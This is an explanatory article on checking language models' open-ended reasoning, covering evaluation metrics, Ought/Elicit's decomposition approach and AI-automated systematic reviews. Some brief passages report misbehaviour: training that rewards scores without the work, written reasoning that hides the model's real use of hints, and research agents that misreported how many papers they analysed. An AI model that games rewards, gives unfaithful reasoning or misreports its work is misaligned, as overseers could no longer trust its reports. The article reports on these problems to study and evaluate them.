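# Can language models reason soundly about research plans, interventions and long-range decisions?

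## What open-ended reasoning is, and how its quality can be checked

Open-ended reasoning is reasoning about a question that has no agreed correct answer at the time someone answers it, such as which study to run, which programme to fund, or what a policy will do over several decades. Scientists, officials and charities do this work, and developers now try to pass part of it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. The research laboratory Ought set out in 2022 to automate open-ended reasoning, by which it meant synthesising evidence, designing research plans and evaluating interventions. An intervention is an action meant to change an outcome, such as a drug, a law or an aid programme. When a model answers an open-ended question, nobody has the correct answer to compare it with, so people need another way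 to judge the reasoning.

Suppose a funder is considering a programme that chlorinates drinking water in poor rural areas. It has to decide whether to pay for the programme, which study would most reduce its doubt, and what the choice will mean in twenty years, when today's infants are adults and the pumps, pipes and health budgets have changed.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to health programmes in low-income countries, has had to answer the first two questions when deciding what to fund. In 2022 it granted $65 million to the charity Evidence Action for chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The dispensers are tanks beside communal water points, and people use them to add chlorine to the water they collect. Kremer, Luby and colleagues, in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, pooled earlier trials and put the expected fall in child deaths in a new study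 at 23%. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) rates the evidence that chlorination saves young children's lives as moderately strong, but the size of the effect as highly uncertain. A large trial could narrow that uncertainty, but only if enough people in the treated villages drink chlorinated water. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley*, the published case for a $2.1 million grant of May 2025, therefore proposes a smaller pilot in Nigeria to learn whether a trial big enough to detect a change in child deaths is feasible.

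### Verifiable tasks and the other kind

A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check easily and reliably. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Tests can check a program, and proof-checking software can check a formal proof. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Models are easiest to train on tasks with these properties, because each check also provides a training signal.

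The funder's first question scores poorly on these criteria. Informed people disagree about how large the benefit is, measuring it takes years, and the instruments are noisy. Wei's own example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but would take years to test. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points to another obstacle, which is that acceptable answers vary widely. Two competent researchers could design quite different pilots for the funder, and both could be good. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) calls such domains "semi-verifiable". In them, practitioners settle what counts as a good answer by criticising and negotiating with one another.

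Most real questions have some parts that can be checked and others that are open-ended. In the case for a water grant, a reader can check the arithmetic of the cost estimate and look up whether a cited trial exists and reported the stated figure. Judging whether these pieces together support the grant is open-ended. Some open questions also become checkable over time. How many people would use the water dispensers was an open question in 2022, but surveyors had an answer by 2025.

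### Why good prose proves little

Readers could once infer from a clear, well-organised memo that its author had put in effort and had some knowledge of the subject. A language model can now write an equally polished memo on request, for or against a water programme, with almost no effort from the user. Checking the memo's claims has not become correspondingly easier. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

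Experiments can separate the form of an answer from its substance. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models answered graduate economics questions with and without a misleading passage. With the passage, they were right less often, but their explanations stayed coherent. Model judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers, have a related weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), they rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

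A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) documents small models reaching correct final answers through faulty steps. This matters more to a funder than in a quiz, because the funder will apply the same reasoning to the next grant, where the answer may be wrong. Logicians call an argument sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Decisions under uncertainty need a looser standard, in which the premises have good support, the steps hold, and the argument includes the considerations that would change the answer.

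Sound reasoning can also lead to a bad outcome. Evidence Action's monitoring suggested that about 5 million people in Malawi and Uganda were using its chlorine dispensers. Independent surveyors paid by GiveWell put the number below 2 million, and Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* acknowledges the gap. GiveWell did not renew the grant in those two countries. Its staff still regard the 2022 decision to fund the dispensers as reasonable given what they knew then, because randomised trials supported chlorination, Evidence Action had a track record, and no other funder seemed likely to step in.

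GiveWell is more critical of its own oversight. In 2022 it had the monitoring protocols, under which the charity's own employees judged chlorine levels by eye, matching the pink of a water sample to a colour wheel. The independent check cost a little over $900,000, about 1.4% of the grant. To judge the reasoning fairly, we therefore need to know both what the funder knew and what it could cheaply have found out, and the disappointing result doesn't tell us either. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) similarly distinguishes actions that look good in foresight from actions that look good in hindsight.

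### Seven ways to check an answer

The most obvious check is to compare the model's work with an expert's. For example, three water specialists might read a pilot design by the model and one by a colleague, without knowing which is which, and say which they would fund. However, specialists often disagree, and those who agree may all miss the same flaw.

A rubric breaks the specialist's overall impression into specific criteria. For the pilot, the criteria might include whether the plan measures chlorine in the comparison villages as well as the treated ones, and whether it allows for households that fetch water elsewhere. Graders mark each item separately, which makes their verdicts easier to compare. But a rubric credits only what its writer thought to include, and a plan can mention an item without handling it well. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*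 (2026) warns that when the grader is a model, the verdict can shift with the wording of the instructions, the formatting and the design of the rubric.

Someone can also inspect the model's steps, such as which trials it looked for, which it discarded and why, and how it got from a fall in deaths to a cost per life saved. Training or checking a system this way is called process supervision. It is the check best suited to catching answers that are right only by luck, but every step can pass even when the reasoning as a whole leaves out a crucial fact. It also works better for deduction than for inferring the most likely explanation from clues, which complex fields often require, as *Reference-Free Evaluation* points out.

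Testing a forecaster for consistency doesn't require an expert or a known outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives 60% to "GiveWell will fund the large trial by November 2027" and 50% to "it will not". These add up to 110%. A trader could sell the model a ticket on each outcome for 60 and 50 cents, collect $1.10, and pay out only $1 on the winning ticket, whichever it is. The same test can be run today on a question about the world in twenty years. But consistent probabilities can all be wrong, and a forecaster who knows nothing can pass by giving 50% to both statements. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to make it more consistent, its forecasts became no more accurate.

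All of these checks examine the answer itself. Checks against the outside world usually give stronger evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available signals, with formal proof checkers at the top, then computer-run tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and a model's own opinion near the bottom.

A stronger check on a research proposal is to carry it out. The Berkeley team planned to assess 100 Nigerian communities, pick 40 with suitable water systems, install chlorinators in 20 of them at random, and follow all 40 for a year. Such work is slow and expensive, so only a few proposals can be checked this way, and a good idea can produce a poor result if it is carried out badly. Even if the Nigerian pilot succeeded, it would show only that a larger trial could find out whether chlorination saves lives there.

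Waiting for the outcome is a suitable way to check forecasts and funding decisions, but the answer to the twenty-year question comes too late to guide the choice. A single outcome also depends on both judgement and luck, and the measurement may be wrong, as the colour wheel was. The outcome doesn't show what would have happened without the grant, either.

The remaining option is a simulation. A programmer writes rules for disease, migration, budgets and broken pumps in an artificial district, lets the model make decisions there for twenty simulated years, and scores the result in an afternoon. The score depends on those rules, so a strategy that exploits a quirk in them may score well and still fail in a real district.

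### Measures, with small numbers

*Accuracy on pairs* is how often a judge, asked to pick the better of two study designs, picks the one labelled "better" in the answer key. Random guessing scores 50% on average, but the score varies widely in small tests. Over 100 pairs, it falls between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time, so a model that scores 58% may be guessing.

*Sensitivity and specificity.* The funder wants to find every relevant trial before deciding. A search returns 1,000 papers, of which 50 are relevant. A model keeps 45 of the relevant papers and 95 of the 950 irrelevant ones.

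| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of relevant papers kept | 45/50 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of irrelevant papers discarded | 855/950 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of irrelevant papers kept | 95/950 = 10% |

Of the 140 papers the model keeps, fewer than a third are relevant, because irrelevant papers far outnumbered relevant ones. Accuracy alone can be even more misleading, since a program that discards every paper classifies about 95% of them correctly but has a sensitivity of zero. The same measures apply to judging proposals, where the false-positive rate is the share of flawed proposals that a judge passes as sound.

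The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

GiveWell recorded two forecasts with its Berkeley grant: a 60% chance that it would fund a mortality trial as a result, and a 75% chance that the pilot would show at least a halving of *E. coli* contamination relative to the comparison communities. If both come true, their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.0625, a mean of 0.11. If only the first does, the mean is 0.36. Exaggerated forecasts score worse in the long run. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90%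 scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about fourteen happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If half of all pilot studies succeed, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the good studies from the bad.

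*Error in SD units* is used when a model forecasts the size of an effect. The standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely an outcome varies between people, and dividing effects by it puts different outcomes on one scale. If children's weights have an SD of 1.5 kg and a programme adds 0.15 kg, the effect is 0.1 SD. A gain of 2 points on a school test with an SD of 20 is also 0.1 SD. A model that predicted 0.3 SD for either effect has an error of 0.2 SD.

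### Baselines, labels and leaks

The model's error of 0.2 SD was larger than the 0.1 SD error that would have come from predicting no effect at all. A score means little without a baseline, which is the result of some simple alternative on the same questions, such as a coin flip, the average of past trials, last year's software or a person given an hour. The alternative also has to be a serious one. Ding and colleagues list a weak baseline among the reasons why a finished, paper-like manuscript from an AI system may contain no discovery.

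A score also depends on the ground truth, which is whatever the evaluation treats as the right answer. For open-ended questions, this is usually a proxy label, such as a reviewer's mark or a citation count. Some evaluators score a research idea by how closely it resembles a later published paper. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object that this penalises valid ideas that went in another direction. They use "accuracy" only for tasks with an objective label and "agreement" for the rest.

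When experts provide the labels, their disagreement limits how well a score measures a model's reasoning. Suppose two experts each pick the truly better study design 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of pairs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A model as good as the experts will score 82% against either expert's labels. A model that never errs will score 90%, because it loses points wherever the expert was wrong. A score of 80% is therefore close to expert level here, but would be poor in a field where experts agree on 98% of pairs. This calculation assumes that one design really is better, which is sometimes disputed.

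*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of judgement on AI safety proposals, traces some disagreements between experts to real disputes over whether a technique would work and others to one person misreading the text. The researchers who scored the proposals discussed and revised their scores, and the test kept only pairs of proposals with confident ratings and a wide gap in score. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the close calls.

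Contamination can inflate any of these scores. In its basic form, test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, and the model reproduces memorized answers that it seems to have worked out. *Test of Time* (2025) notes that most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check for this directly. One indirect check is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops.

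A model that can search the web may find the answer during the test. If a model is asked today to judge the 2022 dispenser grant as if it were still 2022, its search may return GiveWell's account of how the grant turned out. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks such leaks by severity. In the least severe, the search returns pages that identify the test; in the next, pages that reveal the source or wording of the question; and in the most severe, pages that contain the answer. The paper proposes running the model in a sealed environment, keeping a record of its searches for auditors, and keeping the test questions private or generating new ones. Forecasting questions are another safeguard, because no search can return the result of a trial that has not finished.

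## Ought's plan for Elicit: checking the steps when the result cannot be checked

For questions whose results come too late to check an answer against, Ought's approach was to build a research assistant, Elicit, and check how it reasons. In the spring of 2022 Elicit mainly did literature review, finding and summarising the studies relevant to a question. Ought planned to make it the best tool for this within the year, to automate other research work such as exploration and planning in 2023, and to let users automate their own workflows in 2024. From 2025 onwards, Ought planned for Elicit to transform "any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions".

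Ought began with literature review partly because researchers asked for it. Before the feature existed, about 30% of people signing up said literature review was what they most needed help with. Anyone planning new research also has to know what others have already found. Finally, systematic reviews follow explicit rules for searching, selecting and combining studies, so Ought had a process to imitate and a benchmark to measure against. Planning and strategy have no comparable rules, so success at literature review would be only limited evidence that the approach works for them.

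### The argument for process supervision

Developers can measure within minutes whether a video kept someone watching or a message persuaded them, and train a system on the result, but they can't do this with the effects of a vaccine policy over thirty years. Ought feared that AI trained on measurable results would therefore become good at persuasion well before it became good at forecasting or policy.

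People sometimes trust a result without having seen similar ones. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well. Ought wanted to treat reasoning the same way. A developer would split a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, an approach called factored cognition. People would then demonstrate or grade the short tasks.

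Ought also argued that a system is safer when people understand each of its components. A system trained to get high scores may learn to raise the score without doing the work, and this is harder if people understand the components. When Ought took questions on a public forum in August 2022, one reader objected that the components could themselves pursue the wrong goals. Ought replied that smaller models with narrower tasks are easier to test and less likely to hide a scheme.

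### Taking a question apart

A researcher who asks "What was the effect?" about a paper may be asking a dozen questions at once. Ought breaks the question into steps. Elicit first lists the populations the paper studied, then the interventions tested in each population, then the outcomes measured for each pair of population and intervention. It then looks up the size of each effect and whether it was statistically significant, and finally summarises the results the researcher needs.

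A trial might test chlorine dispensers and hygiene lessons, in both infants and adults, and record diarrhoea, weight and deaths. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 effects. A model that answers in a single step might report the fall in adult diarrhoea to a funder who cares about infant deaths. With a list of all 12 effects, the funder can see which one the answer refers to.

However, an early mistake can do a lot of damage. If the first step misses the infants, six of the twelve effects are lost, and no later step will recover them. Small error rates also add up. If each step is right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and the answer is right only when every step is, then the answer is right 90% of the time with two steps, 60% with ten (about the number of subtasks in Elicit's 2022 workflow), and 36% with twenty. Even if each step is right 99% of the time, a ten-step process gives a wrong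 answer about one time in ten.

Ought knew of the problem and planned to add sanity checks and error correction. These can help a lot. For example, if three independent attempts at a step are each right 95% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. But three runs of the same model are rarely independent, because they tend to misread the same sentence in the same way.

### The 2023 experiments

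In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought tested the approach on questions about research papers. They started with the method Elicit then used, which ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family answer from the top-ranked one. They ran it on papers with known answers, traced each failure to the step that caused it, rewrote that step and tried again. Then they measured accuracy on papers they had held back.

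| Question | Test items | Elicit's method | After decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the groups in each trial? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Assorted questions on language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

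The gains are large, though the second row is based on only 20 papers. The last row is the best evidence that the method generalises, because Reppert and colleagues developed the steps on medical trials and reused them in another field.

Imitating experts added little on the placebo question, although the project was built on that idea. The original method got 14 trials wrong. All 14 used a placebo, but the ranking step had missed the clearest passage. Reppert and colleagues tried two remedies. One copied their own way of reading a trial, by identifying its groups and asking whether any received a placebo. The other put the question to every paragraph and combined the answers, and it produced almost all the improvement. A few keyword rules with no language model scored 94% on the same question, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

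Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers and used them to find the faulty steps. Their experiments therefore show that decomposition helped the models of the time with checkable questions, but they did not test the case that motivated the plan, in which nobody has the answer. Much of the gain also came from helping a model find the relevant parts of a long paper, and current models can process the whole paper at once.

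### Sound steps, poor judgement

Ought's other worked example is the question "How does caffeine affect longevity?" Elicit would find the 1,000 papers most likely to be relevant and drop those from 2015 or earlier. It would then pick out the randomised trials related to longevity and keep those with at least 100 human participants.

A model could carry out each of these steps perfectly and still mislead the researcher if the steps were badly chosen. A trial of caffeine's effect on lifespan would have to run for decades, so the filters might leave nothing, or only short trials that measured something like blood pressure. They would also have removed the studies that follow coffee drinkers for many years, which are weaker evidence of causation but do record deaths. Ought's design lets the researcher see and change the procedure, which is an advantage over a finished essay, but only for a researcher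 who spots the problem.

A model can also fail at combining the steps. Press and colleagues (2022), whose work Reppert and colleagues review, found that a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it had answered every sub-question correctly. That share fell when the model reasoned in writing, and fell further when it asked and answered follow-up questions. The figure is for 2022 models and questions with definite answers, whereas the last step in a funding decision is itself open-ended.

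### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Checking steps is of little use if the model reached its answer some other way. Most current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached that answer. To test this, researchers can add a hint to the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such tests by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. It also reviews work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that a model often keeps writing its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "silent error corrections", in which the model corrects for a mistake internally but leaves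 it in the written reasoning.

The evidence for faithfulness is more encouraging when the task is hard. Emmons and colleagues (2025), also in the review, found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. However, the test used only one type of hint. The paper also cites an experiment in which splitting a question into subquestions improved faithfulness.

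*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain of steps may be real reasoning or an explanation added afterwards. A reader can't tell which from the text alone and has to intervene, for example by changing one step and seeing whether the next one changes accordingly.

An advantage of Ought's kind of decomposition is that it can ensure the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Reppert and colleagues note that this must happen when one call to a model writes the reasoning and a separate call has to answer from that text with no other useful information. The guarantee is weaker if the model learned about the paper in training. It also applies only to the links between calls, since what happens inside each call is as opaque as in any other use of the model.

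### How training on outcomes has fared

In 2022 Ought acknowledged that systems trained end to end on results had displaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing, but it hoped that reasoning might go differently. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) provided early support, reporting that feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final result, even when judged by final results.

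Then developers began training reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This worked very well in mathematics and programming, where the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Elicit, conceded in Elicit's *Against RL* (January 2025) that the method had "many wins left", but objected that it needs a great deal of data wherever the world can't be simulated, encourages models to game the reward, and makes reasoning harder to read. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early model of this type, for example, mixed languages in its written reasoning.

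Ought's approach lost this contest on tasks with checkable answers, but its concern about other tasks has held up better. According to Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), models are progressing much faster where results are easy to verify. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved* (May 2026) adds that models still help little with planning a clinical programme, because they don't seem to form a coherent picture of the situation. Elicit gives no measurements to support this impression, and it sells a product meant to address the problem.

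Stuhlmüller gave a more concrete example in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Elicit's staff had asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the staff later asked how many papers they had analysed, the agents reported that it was not 100. Stuhlmüller called the experiment anecdotal and gave no counts. Someone reading only the finished analysis would have missed the failure, but a record of which papers the agents opened would have exposed it.

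Such records best address the doubts about faithfulness, because the log of a model's searches and file readings shows what it looked at, whatever it writes about its thinking. A model that never opened a paper's methods section can't have assessed the methods. Elicit's agent now writes its procedure as a short program, and software applies the same steps to every paper. Stuhlmüller also pointed out that some conclusions can only be supported by the process used to reach them. For example, to show that no published paper refutes a claim, a researcher has to show that the search would have found such a paper if it existed.

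The founders have also changed their minds about how to check. Jungwon Byun, the other co-founder, said that checking a model's steps in order proved inefficient, and would rather test whether the conclusions are consistent and how much they change when an assumption is changed. Stuhlmüller now considers it an open question whether the solution will look more like checking results or checking processes.

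### The tests Ought set itself, and Elicit in 2026

Ought proposed three ways to find out whether Elicit improves reasoning:

- People with different levels of expertise would write systematic reviews with Elicit, to see whether the results were indistinguishable from experts' reviews.
- Elicit's users would update, then replicate, and finally produce research like GiveWell's reports on interventions.
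- A randomised controlled trial would compare people doing research or reasoning tasks with and without Elicit.

The first test has become less informative now that models write so fluently. The second sets a higher standard, but a model may have seen the published reports in training. The randomised trial is the strongest design because it could show that the tool itself made the difference, though its organisers would still have to decide what counts as better reasoning. Elicit now cites a randomised trial of a narrower skill, extracting data from papers, in which Elicit's rate of made-up information was 1.0%, matching that of experienced reviewers. However, Bianchi and Vogt (2025) concluded from their own comparison that people still need to check Elicit's extractions.

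Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, when Ought (2023) sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. It launched its first research agents, in beta, in December 2025, and in 2026 it offers a tool for systematic reviews and a Research Agent for what it calls high-stakes decisions. The agent searches papers, trial registries, patents and a customer's own files, and writes reports with a source for each claim. Drug companies use it to choose which diseases to pursue and to design trials. These uses are much narrower than "any task", but they do involve evidence, arguments and plans. Elicit chose health economics, which estimates whether a drug is worth its price, partly because the answers are hard to check. It admits that much of this work is persuading authorities to pay.

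To measure the agent's reasoning, the company built its own test, described in Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*. It has 40 tasks drawn from 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. One task concerns studies in which cancer patients who received immunotherapy earlier in the day lived longer, a finding that led researchers to plan at least 13 randomised trials. Its rubric lists 31 weaknesses in the evidence and the decision. Elicit's agent found, for example, that moving the cut-off for "early" from 3:48 p.m. to 3:18 p.m. made the effect disappear. Over all tasks, the agent scored 76.6%, as graded by three models, against 68.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

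Elicit's agent owes its lead to a stage in which another model criticises its draft answer, using a guide to common reasoning errors, and the agent rewrites it. Without this stage, the agent did no better than its rivals in preliminary results. So the measured advantage came from criticising a complete draft, which differs from the supervision of individual steps that Ought proposed in 2022. The test also favours a critic because all of its cases come from reasoning that went wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show how often the agent would argue a drug company out of a good decision.

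## Systematic reviews: otto-SR and Cochrane's trial of AI tools

Ought began with literature review partly because systematic reviews follow written rules, and several groups have since measured how well language models follow those rules. A systematic review gathers every study that meets criteria fixed in advance and works out what the studies show together. Most clinical guidelines rest on such reviews, and Cochrane, an international network of researchers, is known for the high standard of its reviews. A review often takes more than a year, so some of its evidence may be out of date by the time it is published. Human reviewers also make mistakes, mostly minor, in around 15% of the data items they extract, according to an estimate cited in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026).

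### Which steps have an answer key

Suppose a team wants to know whether chlorinating drinking water prevents deaths among young children. It first writes and registers a protocol, which states the question, the kinds of study it will accept and the analysis it plans. Registration makes it harder to change the protocol after seeing the results. The rest of the review has six steps.

| Step | What the team does | Is there a right answer to check against? |
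|---|---|---|
| Search | Runs queries in several databases | In part. Known studies should turn up, but nobody has a list of all the relevant ones |
| Screening | Compares each record with the criteria, first the abstract and then the full paper | Mostly, apart from borderline studies |
| Data extraction | Copies out doses, numbers of participants, deaths and so on | Mostly, since the values are in the papers |
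| Risk of bias | Decides whether a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result | No. Checklists help, but the decision takes judgement |
| Meta-analysis | Combines the results into a weighted average | Yes for the arithmetic, no for the choice of which studies to combine |
| Certainty of evidence | Rates how far to trust the combined result | No |

Even extraction involves some judgement. A paper may report deaths at six months and at twelve, among all the children or only among those who finished the study, and the reviewer has to work out which figure the protocol requires.

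Searching has proved hard to automate. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026), a survey of attempts to automate updates to medical guidelines, describes language-processing tools that returned mostly relevant material but found only 40% of what they should have. It also cites evaluations in which language models wrote usable database queries but could not search or screen reliably enough on their own. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which links claims about AI search tools to the studies behind them, reports that a larger share of Elicit's results was relevant than in the searches behind finished reviews. However, Elicit missed more studies, and its output varied when people repeated a search.

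### What otto-SR achieved

The best-known results on screening are much more favourable. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao, Arora, Cento and colleagues (2025) tested otto-SR, which automates screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. According to the project's website, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a user uploads the citations from a search. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then converts the papers into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data.

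The first phase covered 32,357 citations from five published reviews. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, against 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. otto-SR missed about 3 of every 100 eligible studies and the researchers missed about 18, while both excluded irrelevant papers about equally well. Answers were scored against the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full papers, so if the reviewers had overlooked an eligible trial and otto-SR kept it, that counted as an error by otto-SR.

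The human score also depends on who screens and at what stage, so a system that beats the researchers in one test may only match those in another. Elicit cites 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity for pairs of human reviewers screening abstracts, and claims 97% and 93% for its own tool. Reviewers at that stage tend to keep anything doubtful and discard it later, which explains some of the difference from otto-SR's human baseline.

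With screening tools, too, saving more labour can mean missing more eligible studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) compared three models on abstracts from five reviews. Qwen 2.5 cut the workload most, by 76% to 99%, but found only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% and cut the workload by 62% to 97%.

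In its second phase, otto-SR extracted 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews and got 93.1% right, compared with 79.7% for the researchers. The reference standard was better this time because adjudicators checked the original reviews' data without knowing where each value came from, and their decisions became the standard. otto-SR still got about one value in fifteen wrong, and how much an error matters depends on the value. A misspelt hospital name wouldn't affect a review's conclusions, but swapping the deaths in the treated and untreated groups could make a helpful treatment look harmful.

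Human checking doesn't catch every error either. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet extract data for six reviews in progress, and a human reviewer verified the results. Across 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, the verified output was 91.0% accurate and matched ordinary human-only extraction on 77.2% of them.

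### Agreement on risk of bias

Cao and colleagues' third phase tested risk-of-bias rating, which needs judgement. otto-SR rated 345 studies from 12 reviews, and adjudicators again set the reference ratings. The team measured otto-SR's agreement with those ratings using Gwet's AC2, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.98 for the checklist used on randomised trials, 0.95 for one used on observational studies, and 0.74 for one used on studies of diagnostic tests.

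AC2 can be high when most studies get the same rating, even if the raters disagree about which trials are biased, which is what a review most needs to know. Suppose two raters each call 95 of 100 trials sound and 5 biased, but have no biased trials in common. They agree on 90 trials, and their AC2 is 0.89. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic that corrects for chance differently, is −0.05, because two people assigning those ratings at random would agree about as often. Without knowing how many studies got each rating, we can't tell how far this affects otto-SR's scores.

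Ratings could also agree well and still be wrong. The *Methods Guide for Effectiveness and Comparative Effectiveness Reviews*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says there is little conclusive evidence that risk-of-bias assessments are valid.

### Updating twelve Cochrane reviews

The last phase is the most informative because otto-SR could find studies that earlier reviews had not included. Cao and colleagues ran it on 146,276 citations to reproduce and update the main analyses of all 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra 50 may have been published after the original searches, but according to the project's website, the original reviewers probably missed a median of two studies per review. The models may have been trained on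 the original reviews, which could have helped them find the 64 studies but can't easily explain the others.

With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result. By the usual convention, a result is significant when the 95% interval around the estimated effect excludes zero. Significance can therefore change even when the estimated effect changes little. Suppose a review contains one trial, with an effect of 0.18 SD and a standard error of 0.10. The standard error measures how far chance may have moved the estimate. The interval is 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or −0.02 to 0.38, so the result is not significant. Then otto-SR finds a second trial with the same standard error and an effect of 0.12. A meta-analysis usually weights each trial by one over its squared standard error, so the two trials count equally and the average effect is 0.15.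 The combined standard error falls to 0.10/√2, or about 0.07, and the interval becomes 0.01 to 0.29. The estimated benefit is smaller but now significant, which does not by itself settle whether a doctor should change treatment.

People had a larger part in this phase than the first publicity suggested. The abstract on the project's website says that models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". The revised abstract drops both claims, though Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 still uses the word "superhuman". The revised abstract explains that two people reviewed every discrepancy, and that the meta-analyses used screening and extraction results that two people had verified. This checking matters at such a scale because, if the specificity from the first phase held across all 146,276 citations, about 3,000 irrelevant papers would get through.

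The team also said the update took two days and would have taken people about 12 work-years. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2026) notes that the second figure assumes one year per review. The saving also depends on whether the time people spend checking the software's work is counted. Outsiders have had little chance to measure the saving themselves, because the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians.

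### A comparison that favoured people

Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, got much worse results from models of about the same age. They asked chatbots to reproduce a review the team had already published on a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. That review had started from 4,362 references and included 18 studies.

In February 2025 the best performer, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, listed 8 of the 18 studies, along with 10 that did not exist. Two months later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 13 and invented none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could not be tested on this task because it had no access to the database. The researchers also tested DeepSeek's R1, Mistral's Le Chat, xAI's Grok 3, OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

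Unlike otto-SR, which started with a list of citations, these chatbots had to find the studies as well as judge them. Sollini and colleagues also used one plain instruction per task, to imitate a team with no skill in writing prompts. When the researchers gave the chatbots the 18 papers and asked only for the data, the gap largely closed. In April, R1 filled in 93.4% of the 198 table entries correctly, close to otto-SR's 93.1%, though the two studies graded different material. But results varied a great deal. o4-mini-high got half of the entries right, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell from 92.4% in February to 81.8% in April, although it was nominally the same model.

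A customised version of ChatGPT did poorly at assessing risk of bias, matching the human ratings on 56% of the studies, with a kappa of 0.29. The full drafts of the review were also unsatisfactory, and every section except some of the titles was at best partly appropriate.

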